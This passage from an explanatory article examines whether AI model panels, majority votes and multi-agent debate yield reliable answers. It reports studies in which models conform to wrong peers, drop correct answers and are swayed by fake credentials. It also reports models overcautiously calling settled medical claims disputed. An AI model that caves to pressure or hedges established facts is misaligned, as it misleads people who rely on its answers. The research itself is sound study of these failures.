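Kim and colleagues then looked for traits that predict a match. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy had a much larger effect. They estimated that two models of average accuracy from the same company would match on about 62% of their joint errors, compared with about 74% for two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy.

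Some of this agreement comes from the tests themselves. People who write multiple-choice tests include tempting wrong answers, so any two test-takers will match more often than if they picked at random. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figure, especially for strong models. When the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and these cases make up a larger share of strong models' recorded errors because they make few real ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores how hard each question is. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, their result means we can't assume that products with different names make different mistakes.

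Shared errors also affect a model that reviews other models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A synthesising model that reads a panel's answers can fail in the same way.

### A vote that loses to its best member

A newer test shows how such overlap affects an actual vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, compared with 84.3% for a majority vote of all 15.

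With the same individual accuracies and independent errors, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. All 15 models would have been right together on about 3 questions, but they were on 95. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 60% on HELM comes from a different test and perhaps a different way of counting, so the two figures don't show that overlap has grown. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document the models had not received, or on a court ruling too recent for their training data. The models fail together on such questions because they all lack the same fact, as A, B, C and E lack the laboratory result in the drug case.

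Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is true only in comparison with the best model. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6%, so it would have helped somebody who didn't know which model to trust. The test also gave every model an equal vote, including the weakest, which scored 57.7%, so it doesn't show that weighting votes by past accuracy would have failed.

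At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 people guessing blindly among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. Manrique and colleagues read the models' score as a sign that the group has the right answer but a vote cannot recover it. The score is little evidence of what a better rule could achieve, because that rule would also have to identify which of the 15 models is right.

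### When three strong models agree

Patients and doctors often need to know whether agreement among a few good chatbots is enough to settle a question. Researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg studied this for health claims and published the results in *Scientific Reports*. According to Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации*, a Russian press report, they collected 108 claims on subjects such as vaccination, vitamins and alternative medicine. Medical specialists helped label each claim true, false or disputed. Ten models then rated the claims in Russian and English, under four sets of instructions and several randomness settings, with three repeats, which produced about 90,000 ratings.

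The three strongest models agreed on 90 of the 108 claims, and their shared verdict was right on 69% of those 90, judged against the experts' verdicts. A vote of three models over all the claims was right 67.6% of the time, about as often as one stable model alone, so knowing that the three agreed gave the reader almost no extra information.

The models' errors were mostly calling claims disputed when the experts had rated them true or false. The models rated nearly 60% of claims as disputed, while the experts rated only 26% that way. When the models rated a claim true or false, they were right in 87% to 96% of cases. Dmitry Beskromny, the founder of a communications agency, told Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья*, a second Russian press account, that 26 of the 28 wrong unanimous verdicts were errors of this kind. For example, the experts rated the claim that rosehip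 decoction raises blood sugar as false, but the models called it disputed because somebody might drink it with sugar or honey.

So the three models shared a habit of caution more than a set of false beliefs. This is less dangerous than all three wrongly answering "safe", but it can make a medical myth look like an open scientific question. Requiring the models to give a verdict on the claim exactly as stated might remove some of the errors, but adding a fourth model with the same habit would not.

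### Does it help to mix model families?

Mixing model families reduces error correlation, though the size of the reduction varies a good deal between studies. Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. For a panel of ten, this difference raises the effective number of independent advisers from 1.4 to 2.2. At a correlation of 0.40, that number could not exceed 2.5, however many new families were added.

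Stronger models may differ less from one another. In the Colombian test, Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups matched the models' ability rather than their developer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of this similarity is unavoidable, because two models that are both usually right must also usually agree.

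*Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports significance tests that imply a large overlap in errors between models from different companies, although the paper concludes that their error patterns diverge. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered 233 exam questions and got 5, 8 and 9 wrong, respectively. The paper used McNemar's test, which depends only on the questions that exactly one of two models missed. For GPT-5.1 and Claude, the reported p-value of 0.375 fits the exact form of the test only if GPT-5.1 missed one question that Claude got right and Claude missed four that GPT-5.1 got right. Both models therefore missed the same four other questions. The same reasoning gives four shared errors between GPT-5.1 and Gemini. If errors were independent, the expected overlap in either pair would be about 0.2 questions. These counts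 imply a correlation of about 0.6, but they rest on a handful of questions, some of which may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

Random noise in advisers' answers lowers the correlation between their errors, so low correlation alone doesn't make a panel better. Begin and colleagues raised the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B, which controls how random its answers are. Between 0.3 and 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, which would make ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent advisers, but each copy's accuracy dropped to 61.9%. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, worked better because it lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy.

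Whether a weaker but different adviser helps depends on the questions that divide the others. Suppose two advisers are each right with probability p on questions with two options, and they disagree on a share d of them. Exactly one is right whenever they disagree, so both are right on p − d/2 of all questions. A third adviser then has the deciding vote on the disputed ones. If it is right on a share r of those, the majority of three is right with probability

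p − d/2 + rd = p + d(r − ½)

A third adviser helps if it is right on more than half of the questions where the first two disagree. Its accuracy on the rest doesn't matter. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the first two disagree on 16% of questions, and a third adviser that is right on 60% of these raises the panel's accuracy to 81.6%. A third copy of the same model may add nothing, because copies tend to disagree where the model is close to undecided. A weaker model from another family can therefore be the better choice, but somebody has to check its accuracy on the disputed questions, which are usually harder than average.

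Adding weaker advisers to a clearly better one is riskier. The earlier panel of one adviser with 0.9 accuracy and two with 0.8 has a majority that is right 92.8% of the time if all errors are independent. If the two weaker advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the best adviser's, this falls to 86.4%, because the weaker two wrongly outvote the best adviser on 10.8% of questions and correct it on only 7.2%. Something similar probably happened in the Colombian vote, where many middling models shared misconceptions. Kim and colleagues likewise found that employers in a simulated job market hired the best applicants when they used each company's latest model, even though those models were more alike than models picked at random.

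A panel may gain more diversity from advisers that don't work like language models. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from an Australian research organisation, recommends adding human review and rule-based checks where feasible, and treating unanimous agreement on unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign. For the drug question, a rule-based check could be a short program that compares the patient's kidney results with the dosing limits on the drug label. It could answer very few other questions, but a misconception shared by all five language models would not affect it.

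## Does open discussion make the answer more accurate than a vote?

When the advisers are about equally able and have the same facts, open discussion has mostly been little more accurate than an immediate vote, and in several experiments it was less accurate. Discussion could in principle do better than a vote, because a single good argument could persuade a wrong majority.

### The standard procedure

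Most experiments follow a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). The advisers in this "debate" are not assigned sides to argue. As in the open discussion in the drug case, they answer separately, revise their answers in rounds, and then take a majority vote. In the typical version that Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) use in *Debate or Vote*, the advisers exchange their full responses, including their reasoning, usually for two or three rounds. They all reply at once, so none of them sees another's answer from the current round.

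In a sparse version, each adviser reads only some of the others' responses. In a centralised version, one adviser reads all the responses and writes the group's updated answer.

Du and colleagues argued that models reason better and make fewer factual errors when they read and criticise one another's work. An adviser that has made a calculation error can find it by comparing its steps with another's. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, reports that their method raised accuracy on arithmetic from roughly 70% to 95% with three advisers. But the procedure ends in a vote, and three independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would reach 78.4% by voting on their first answers. Measuring what the discussion adds therefore requires a comparison with that vote, not with a single adviser.

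### What the vote contributes by itself

Choi and colleagues made this comparison with five copies of Qwen2.5 7B and, separately, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. Their seven tests covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, common sense, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and choosing the more helpful or less harmful of two texts. The figures below are averages over the seven tests.

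| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of discussion, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Two rounds, sparse version | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds, centralised version | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting raised accuracy over a single adviser's by 10.4 points with Llama and 4.9 points with Qwen. Adding two rounds of discussion reduced accuracy by 3.1 points with both models. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate, though they don't give a percentage. On these averages, voting accounts for more than the whole gain, because discussion lowered accuracy.

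Most of the loss comes from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time without discussion and 76% after two rounds. Across the other five tests, discussion scored 1.3 points higher than the vote with Qwen and 1.4 points lower with Llama. Each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so gaps this small could be due to chance. With three copies of GPT-4 on four of the tests, discussion and the vote differed by a point or less after one round. The evidence against discussion is therefore strong for mathematics with small models, and elsewhere these tests mostly show no benefit from the extra work.

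### Why the average adviser should not improve

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model of how an adviser's belief changes. They represent the belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An adviser with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. For each answer it reads in a round, including its own, the adviser adds 1 to that answer's count.

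Suppose five advisers all start with counts of 3 and 2. On average, three of their five answers are right, so the counts become 6 and 4, and the belief in the right answer is still 60%. In any particular discussion it will move. If four of the five happen to answer correctly, the counts become 7 and 3, and the belief rises to 70%. If only two do, it falls to 50%. In general, if the counts add up to S and the adviser reads n answers that are each right with probability p, its expected new belief is

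(pS + pn) / (S + n) = p

Discussion can raise or lower the advisers' accuracy on a single question, but over many questions the average adviser is right as often after the discussion as before it. Accuracy here behaves like a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game.

The final vote can still get worse. In the example, an immediate vote of five is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five advisers hold the same belief, between 30% and 80%, depending on which answers they read. Averaged over these cases, a vote on their new answers is right 66.7% of the time. The panel loses more accuracy when the first answers are unusually bad than it gains when they are unusually good. More rounds cannot correct a bad start, because its effect remains in the counts.

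If the model is right, discussion can help only if something steers advisers towards the right answer. Choi and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with Qwen. Freezing every right answer as soon as an adviser gave it raised average accuracy to 82.4% after three rounds, but this requires knowing the right answers. Two other rules avoided that requirement by using the previous round's majority. In one, advisers that agreed with the majority kept their answers, and in the other, each adviser adopted the majority answer with probability 30%. Both reached about 76% after two rounds, which is better than ordinary discussion but slightly below the 76.9% from voting without discussion, so the rules recovered most of the accuracy that discussion had lost.

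### Three advisers who copy one another

An even simpler model shows what a panel loses when advisers are influenced by each other's answers and not by the merits. In a panel of three, a randomly chosen adviser copies the answer of one of the other two, also chosen at random, and this repeats until all three agree.

Suppose two advisers are right and one is wrong. The next change is equally likely to make all three right or to leave only one right. Let a be the chance that the group settles on the right answer when it starts with two right advisers, and b the chance when it starts with one. Then a = ½ + ½b and b = ½a, which gives a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. An immediate vote would certainly have been right, but copying leads this group to the wrong answer one time in three.

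Copying also rescues some wrong majorities, since a group that starts with one right answer ends right one time in three. When each adviser is right with probability 0.6, all three start right in 21.6% of cases, two in 43.2% and one in 28.8%. The group therefore ends right with probability

0.216 + 0.432 × 2/3 + 0.288 × 1/3 = 0.60

An immediate vote is right 64.8% of the time. Copying thus returns the accuracy of a single adviser, and it would do so with five advisers or a hundred, because the chance of ending right equals the share of right answers at the start. (If each adviser were right only 40% of the time, copying would give 40% and a vote 35.2%, so copying does less damage when the majority is usually wrong.)

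Real advisers read arguments as well as answers, so they may be more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose when two advisers who disagree meet, the wrong one is r times as likely as the right one to switch to the other's answer. For three advisers, each with accuracy p, discussion is as accurate as an immediate vote when r = √(p/(1 − p)).

| Accuracy of each adviser | Immediate vote of three | Copying without regard to merit | r needed to match the vote |
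|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64.8% | 60% | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 89.6% | 80% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 90% | 3 |

The more accurate the advisers are, the more strongly discussion has to favour right answers to improve on a vote, because a good panel's vote leaves few errors to correct and many right answers to lose. At an accuracy of 0.8, discussion helps only if a wrong adviser is more than twice as likely to give way as a right one. The actual ratio depends on the task and the advisers, and cannot be derived from a theorem.

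### How well the assumptions hold

Choi and colleagues' theorem has the same limit. An adviser in their model adds 1 to its count for whichever answer it reads, however good or bad the argument. If sound arguments persuade more often than unsound ones, the average belief in the correct answer will rise, and if fluent but wrong arguments persuade more often, it will fall. The theorem assumes that neither happens, and the proof doesn't establish that this assumption holds for language models.

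The theorem also assumes that each adviser's belief equals the average belief of the advisers it reads. This is true when identical advisers all read one another, but it can fail when each reads only its neighbours in a ring, or when the panel mixes different models. For mixed panels, Choi and colleagues prove the weaker result that the group's average belief stays constant if everyone reads everyone and all the advisers are equally firm, meaning that each adviser's counts add up to the same total.

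Discussion can raise or lower the advisers' average accuracy, depending on which of them is firmer. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and another 60%, an average of 75%. If both have counts totalling 5, one exchange brings them to about 86% and 64%, and the average stays at 75%. If the better adviser's counts total 20 instead, its accuracy hardly changes, and the average rises to 76.5%. If the weaker adviser is the firmer one, the average falls to 73.5%. So even advisers that only count answers can gain from discussion, as long as the more accurate ones are firmer.

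The measurements only partly fit the theory. Choi and colleagues show that the five advisers' average accuracy stays roughly flat from round to round, but their series starts after the first exchange. That exchange took Qwen's accuracy from 81.4% for a single adviser to an average of 54.0% on arithmetic, and from 87.1% to 77.4% on GSM8K, large falls that a martingale does not predict. On the other five tests, the first exchange changed Qwen's average by less than two points, as the theory predicts, although accuracy in formal logic then fell from 49.4% to 40.5% over the next four rounds.

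Some of the fall in mathematics accuracy may come from the experiment's limit of 512 tokens (word fragments) per reply. An adviser that discussed the others' working at length could reach the limit before giving its final answer. The larger Qwen2.5 32B scored only 75.7% alone on GSM8K, well below the 7B version, which also suggests a problem with how answers were collected.

Changing the program that extracts answers can reverse which method scores higher. When Choi and colleagues used the extraction rules of Du and colleagues on GSM8K, discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they made advisers write the final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0% and discussion 88.7%. Some of the early evidence for discussion may therefore reflect answers that became easier for a program to read rather than better reasoning.

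### Three further tests

How a discussion ends also affects its accuracy. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three copies of Llama 3, each with a different expert role, on questions from six tests. Some groups voted after at least three rounds of discussion, while others stopped as soon as enough members agreed. With the 8B model, voting was 13.2 points better on average on reasoning tests, and stopping on agreement was 2.8 points better on knowledge tests. Almost all of voting's advantage in reasoning came from two of the three reasoning tests, one on murder mysteries and one on reading comprehension. On the third, StrategyQA, the two methods scored the same.

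Every vote in this comparison followed a discussion, so the comparison cannot show whether discussion helped. Two other findings give more direct evidence. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly but unevenly as the number of discussion rounds before the vote rose from one to ten. Accuracy rose by up to 3.3% when every adviser had to draft its own answer before reading anything, and by up to 7.4% under a method that restricted communication between the advisers. Both changes help keep the advisers' judgments independent, which voting depends on to work well.

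Kota compared voting and discussion on the task of settling prediction markets, which requires deciding from the available evidence whether an event happened. Three models, GPT-5 Nano (labelled GPT-4o in the thesis's tables), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, received the same retrieved documents for 1,189 questions with known outcomes. A majority vote over their separate answers was right 82.9% of the time. After the models exchanged answers and reasons once, the vote was right 76.1% of the time, worse than any of the three models working alone.

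On the 1,170 questions that both procedures answered, voting was right and discussion wrong on 117, and the reverse was true on 37. These counts don't show how individual models revised their answers, but the three models were 8.0, 5.7 and 4.9 percentage points less accurate after the discussion than when they worked separately. If their first answers in the discussion were as accurate as their separate ones, they changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones, by about 95, 68 and 58 questions.

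Kota attributes the loss to confidently wrong models that persuaded others to abandon right answers, and suggests that arithmetic is safer because an adviser can check a derivation step by step. Discussion also lost on mathematics in Choi and colleagues' results, which counts against this explanation unless truncated or unreadable answers caused most of that loss. In the thesis, discussion was ten points ahead on questions about companies, but there were only 50 of those, and a few such reversals are to be expected across 16 categories.

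Discussion made forecasts slightly more accurate in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025). Groups of three models estimated probabilities for 202 questions about future events, read one another's estimates and reasons, and then estimated again. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much stronger than those in most debate experiments. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so lower is better.

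| Group | Information | Before the exchange | After it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided among them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided among them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

A fall from 0.501 to 0.481 means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes rose from about 0.606 to 0.618. The p-value of 0.017 is above the 0.0125 threshold that the usual correction for four comparisons would set. Still, the pattern is plausible. Identical models also got a second look and did not improve, so a second look alone probably doesn't explain the gain in the mixed groups.

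Kota's panel was also mixed, shared evidence and made one exchange, yet it lost nearly seven points. Its models had to answer yes or no, so they could only ignore a doubtful argument or switch sides, while a forecaster could respond by lowering a probability from 0.70 to 0.65. The forecasters were also stronger models. Neither study varied the answer format or model strength, so the cause of the different results is unknown.

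### Which tasks and panels favour discussion

The largest gains come from logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used puzzles in which the solver has to work out whether each character is a knight who tells the truth, a knave who lies or a spy who may do either. Most teams had three models, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each model first solved the whole puzzle alone. The team then discussed one character at a time, and each model could revise its view of that character before the team moved on. A vote on each character decided the final solution, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 broke ties.

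| Characters in the puzzle | Vote before discussion | Vote after it | Average adviser before | Average adviser after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

Neutral updating cannot explain how much the average adviser improved. In a logic puzzle, a right argument has an unusual advantage because anyone who follows it can see that a wrong assignment contradicts one of the statements. The copying model's r should therefore be high. But the first vote was also a poor baseline, since it solved only half as many of the smallest puzzles as the average adviser. Weaker advisers probably outvoted the best one on individual characters, and a solution counted only if every character was right.

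The discussion also used far more computation. If each step takes one call, three advisers need 3 calls to solve a four-character puzzle separately and about 30 to complete the whole procedure. Wu and colleagues' main results include no reflection control, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the exchange and how much from working through the puzzle step by step.

In these experiments, the strength of the models mattered most. Teams of strong models did best, and a mix of different strong models did slightly better than copies of one. Changing the order or length of the discussion, or whether confidence scores were visible, did little to help a team of weak models. In a regression over 745 puzzles, the accuracy of the first answers was the most important predictor of final accuracy. Final accuracy was also higher when the team started without a clear majority, which makes sense,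 since discussion can do little harm when a vote would be unreliable anyway.

Differences between advisers help only if the advisers actually differ in what they can do. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen2.5 7B roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On professional medicine questions, discussion was more accurate than the vote (84.2% versus 82.4%). On GSM8K, with roles such as mathematician and lawyer, discussion was less accurate (80.3% versus 93.7%).

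In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) defend debate but blame its failures on the usual instructions, which lead advisers to seek agreement. They asked pairs of models to detect mistakes in GPT-4's responses, a task where different models tend to miss different mistakes. Ordinary discussion beat the better model of the pair only when the two were about equally able. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, it scored 85.0, compared with 82.2 for GPT-4o-mini alone. When the much weaker Mistral Small replaced Llama, the score fell to 75.0. When the two models disagreed, which one was right had little effect on the answer they settled on, much as in the copying example.

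In the alternative, ColMAD, each adviser is told to supply evidence the other has missed, accept correct points and look for weaknesses in its own claims. A program checks that their quotations are exact. The advisers hold a discussion only if their first answers differ, and a judge model then reads the exchange and decides. Over ten runs, ColMAD beat the better single model by 2.1 to 2.6 points when the two advisers were about equally able.

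Those scores are F2 scores, which penalise missed errors more than false alarms. If 60% of the responses contain an error, a detector that flags every response scores 88, so a protocol can raise its F2 partly by flagging more responses. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini and Llama, ColMAD gained 4.1 points on F2 but only 1.4 on F1, which weighs missed errors and false alarms equally. F2 may be the right measure for someone checking for dangerous errors, but the smaller F1 gain is a better guide to how much more accurate the judgements became.

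Chen and colleagues matched the computation used for voting and discussion. They let single models answer up to 14 times and take a majority, and let the pair vote over as many as 28 answers. Both kinds of vote levelled off below ColMAD. By contrast, Choi and colleagues compared 5 calls for a vote with 15 for two rounds of discussion, while Kota and Schneider and Schramm compared 3 calls for a vote with 6 for discussion. This mismatch strengthens the case against discussion in the tests it lost, because it did worse with more computation. Where discussion won, as in forecasting, three more independent answers might have helped as much, and this still needs to be tested.

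ColMAD did not have an advantage on every task. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B reached 90.6% with ColMAD at 16 calls, while Qwen alone reached 90.8%. On a harder mathematics competition, ColMAD scored 20.0% and Qwen alone scored 13.3% with the same number of calls, but the difference was only two problems out of thirty, and ColMAD scored lower than Qwen with 4 or 8 calls. ColMAD also skips unnecessary discussions and leaves the verdict to a judge, so its gains are evidence for a more controlled exchange than the open discussion that Du and colleagues proposed.

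## Is agreement reached by discussion evidence that the answer is right?

Agreement is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the advisers were less likely to agree on a wrong answer than on a right one. For example, three advisers might each be right with probability 0.8 on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. The odds that one adviser's answer is right are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. If the other two reach the same answer independently, each multiplies the odds by 4, bringing them to 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. If the other two copied the first, they would have agreed whether it was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%.

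Most panels fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose each later adviser copies the first with probability c and otherwise answers independently. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that the first answer is right by (c + 0.8(1 − c)) / (c + 0.2(1 − c)).

| Chance that each later adviser copies | Odds when all three agree | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
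| 0.25 | 18 to 1 | 94.8% |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 5.6 to 1 | 84.9% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Advisers can also reach agreement by pooling their answers well. Suppose the three always settle on the answer that at least two of them gave first. They end every discussion unanimous and are right 89.6% of the time, or odds of 8.6 to 1. This is better than one adviser but far short of 64 to 1, because the discussions that end unanimous include those that began with a split. The advisers are right 98.5% of the time when all three agreed from the start, but only 80% of the time when they started two to one. A protocol should keep the first answers so that a doctor can tell these cases apart.

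### Three advisers with one opinion

In a study from October 2026, Batra and colleagues measured how discussion changes what agreement means. They put 2,400 questions to panels of three AI advisers. The advisers on each panel were copies of the same model, and the study used three small open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters. A third of the questions tested knowledge and reasoning, a third moral judgement, and a third safety, such as whether to refuse a harmful request. The panel discussions and the reflection control each ran for three rounds.

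| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first vote → after discussion | 88.0% → 89.2% | 77.3% → 77.8% | up 1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity, reflection → discussion | 6.6% → 9.8% | 11.8% → 19.2% | up 3.6 points |
| Effective number of advisers, reflection → discussion | 1.31 → 1.07 | 1.62 → 1.07 | 1.27 → 1.07 |

Discussion therefore improved accuracy by about one point over an immediate vote in two models, and Llama's half-point gain could be chance. In all three models, unanimous wrong answers were more common with discussion than with reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. Although Llama gained slightly overall, its accuracy on knowledge questions fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, and its unanimous wrong answers on those questions rose from 11.0% to 22.9%.

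The accuracy and wrong-unanimity figures cover only questions that had a reference answer and a fixed set of options, and for which a program could read every adviser's first and last answers. If questions with unreadable answers are included, discussion appears to raise accuracy by about three points. Batra and colleagues call this an artefact, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round and were counted as errors, which lowered the vote's score.

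The panels continued for twelve rounds on 600 of the questions. Qwen's panels ended unanimous on 99.3% of these after discussion and 83.6% after reflection. When nearly every discussion ends in agreement, agreement is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, so a unanimous answer is only about as reliable as the panel's average answer.

The change was largest on questions that had divided the panel at the start. After twelve rounds of discussion, 94% to 99% of the initially divided panels were unanimous, compared with 35% to 37% after reflection. By the effective-number formula, three advisers were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones after discussion and 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. These equivalents are less certain because they cover only divided panels with a reference answer, and a related measure in the same study was based on only about 45 such panels.

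Advisers who always agree are always right or wrong together, so their effective number will be near 1 even if discussion didn't waste the panel's knowledge. The imaginary panel that always adopts its first majority would also score 1, although it beats a single adviser. So it matters how the panels came to agree. Among those that started two to one and ended unanimous, the first majority prevailed in 76% of cases with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma. If three advisers copied one another at random, they would settle on the first majority 67% of the time, which isn't much lower.

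Discussion also usually failed to correct a wrong majority. When most of a panel started with the same wrong answer, all three advisers gave that answer after discussion 76% of the time with both Qwen and Llama. After reflection, they did so 54% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Llama.

Discussion also produced agreement on questions that have no right answer. Compared with reflection, it raised Qwen's rate of unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and by 34 points on public policy questions. One moral question was whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the top and bottom groups. A unanimous answer to that question mostly shows that the advisers influenced one another.

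### How a peer's message changes an answer

Batra and colleagues next tested when an adviser's answer changes. They took replies in which an adviser had switched answers, cut them off before the adviser had written any reasoning of its own, and forced an immediate answer. With Qwen, 65.4% of the switches in discussion were already in place at that point, compared with 22.3% under reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. Roughly half to two thirds of the switches made in discussion therefore came before the adviser wrote its reasons for them, so careful explanations in a transcript are weak evidence that the advisers checked anything.

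The advisers may still have responded to the arguments, since a model can do so while reading them. Peers' reasoning influenced them more than bare answers did. Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either a peer's answer alone or the peer's reasoning alone, and measured the change in the odds of the peer's option. The answer multiplied those odds by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning by about 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence with Qwen and 60% with Gemma. They don't report whether sound reasoning had more influence than unsound reasoning, which determines whether discussion corrects errors.

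The stated source of a message also affected its influence. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's text as the adviser's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, the odds on that answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. In another test, they described the peer as a tenured professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

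| Change in the description of the peer | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor record → strong record | odds × 1.75 | odds × 2.4 | odds × 6.7 |
| Member of the public → professor | odds × 1.08 | odds × 1.01 | odds × 2.2 |

All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than a peer with no description. Giving a good record more weight than a title is sensible, and a protocol could use this by telling advisers how accurate each peer has been. But the records in the experiment were only labels in a prompt, not based on any past answers, so a false label would presumably have the same effect.

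An adviser that gives in to the others may not have changed its internal assessment. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models under social pressure and reported that models that yielded to a majority still represented their original premise. If so, a unanimous panel may contain disagreement that the transcript does not show.

### When advisers conform

In a 1951 experiment on conformity, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the length of a line while actors around them agreed on a wrong answer. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) reports his finding that people made errors 2.8% of the time with one actor giving the wrong answer, 12.8% with two and 33.3% with three. Adding more actors had little further effect. Researchers have adapted this design for language models by scripting the peers' answers, which lets them vary one thing at a time.

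*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. Twenty-three open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters answered questions alone, then again after reading answers attributed to peers. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA (hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without answer options). The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

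| What the adviser reads | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers who all agree | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Conformity rose on every test when the number of wrong peers went from one to four, but a handful of peers seems to be enough for most of the effect, as with Asch's subjects. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), which used panels of seven, Llama 3 70B's conformity rate in one set-up fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six peers to three. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. In *Everyone Conforms,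 No One Believes* (2026), conformity among copies of GPT-4o-mini stayed between 55% and 65% as the group grew from 10 to 40, though the prompt told the dissenting agents to fit in.

Whether an adviser conforms depends more on its own uncertainty than on its size. Hussain and Nielbo found no relation between conformity and a model's parameter count, but models that were more accurate on MMLU conformed less. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.92. Some of this conformity came from models abandoning correct answers they had only guessed, so Hussain and Nielbo looked separately at answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer. Against four wrong peers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. On SimpleQA, models abandoned numbers and dates more often than names of people, perhaps because they have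 fewer ways to check them.

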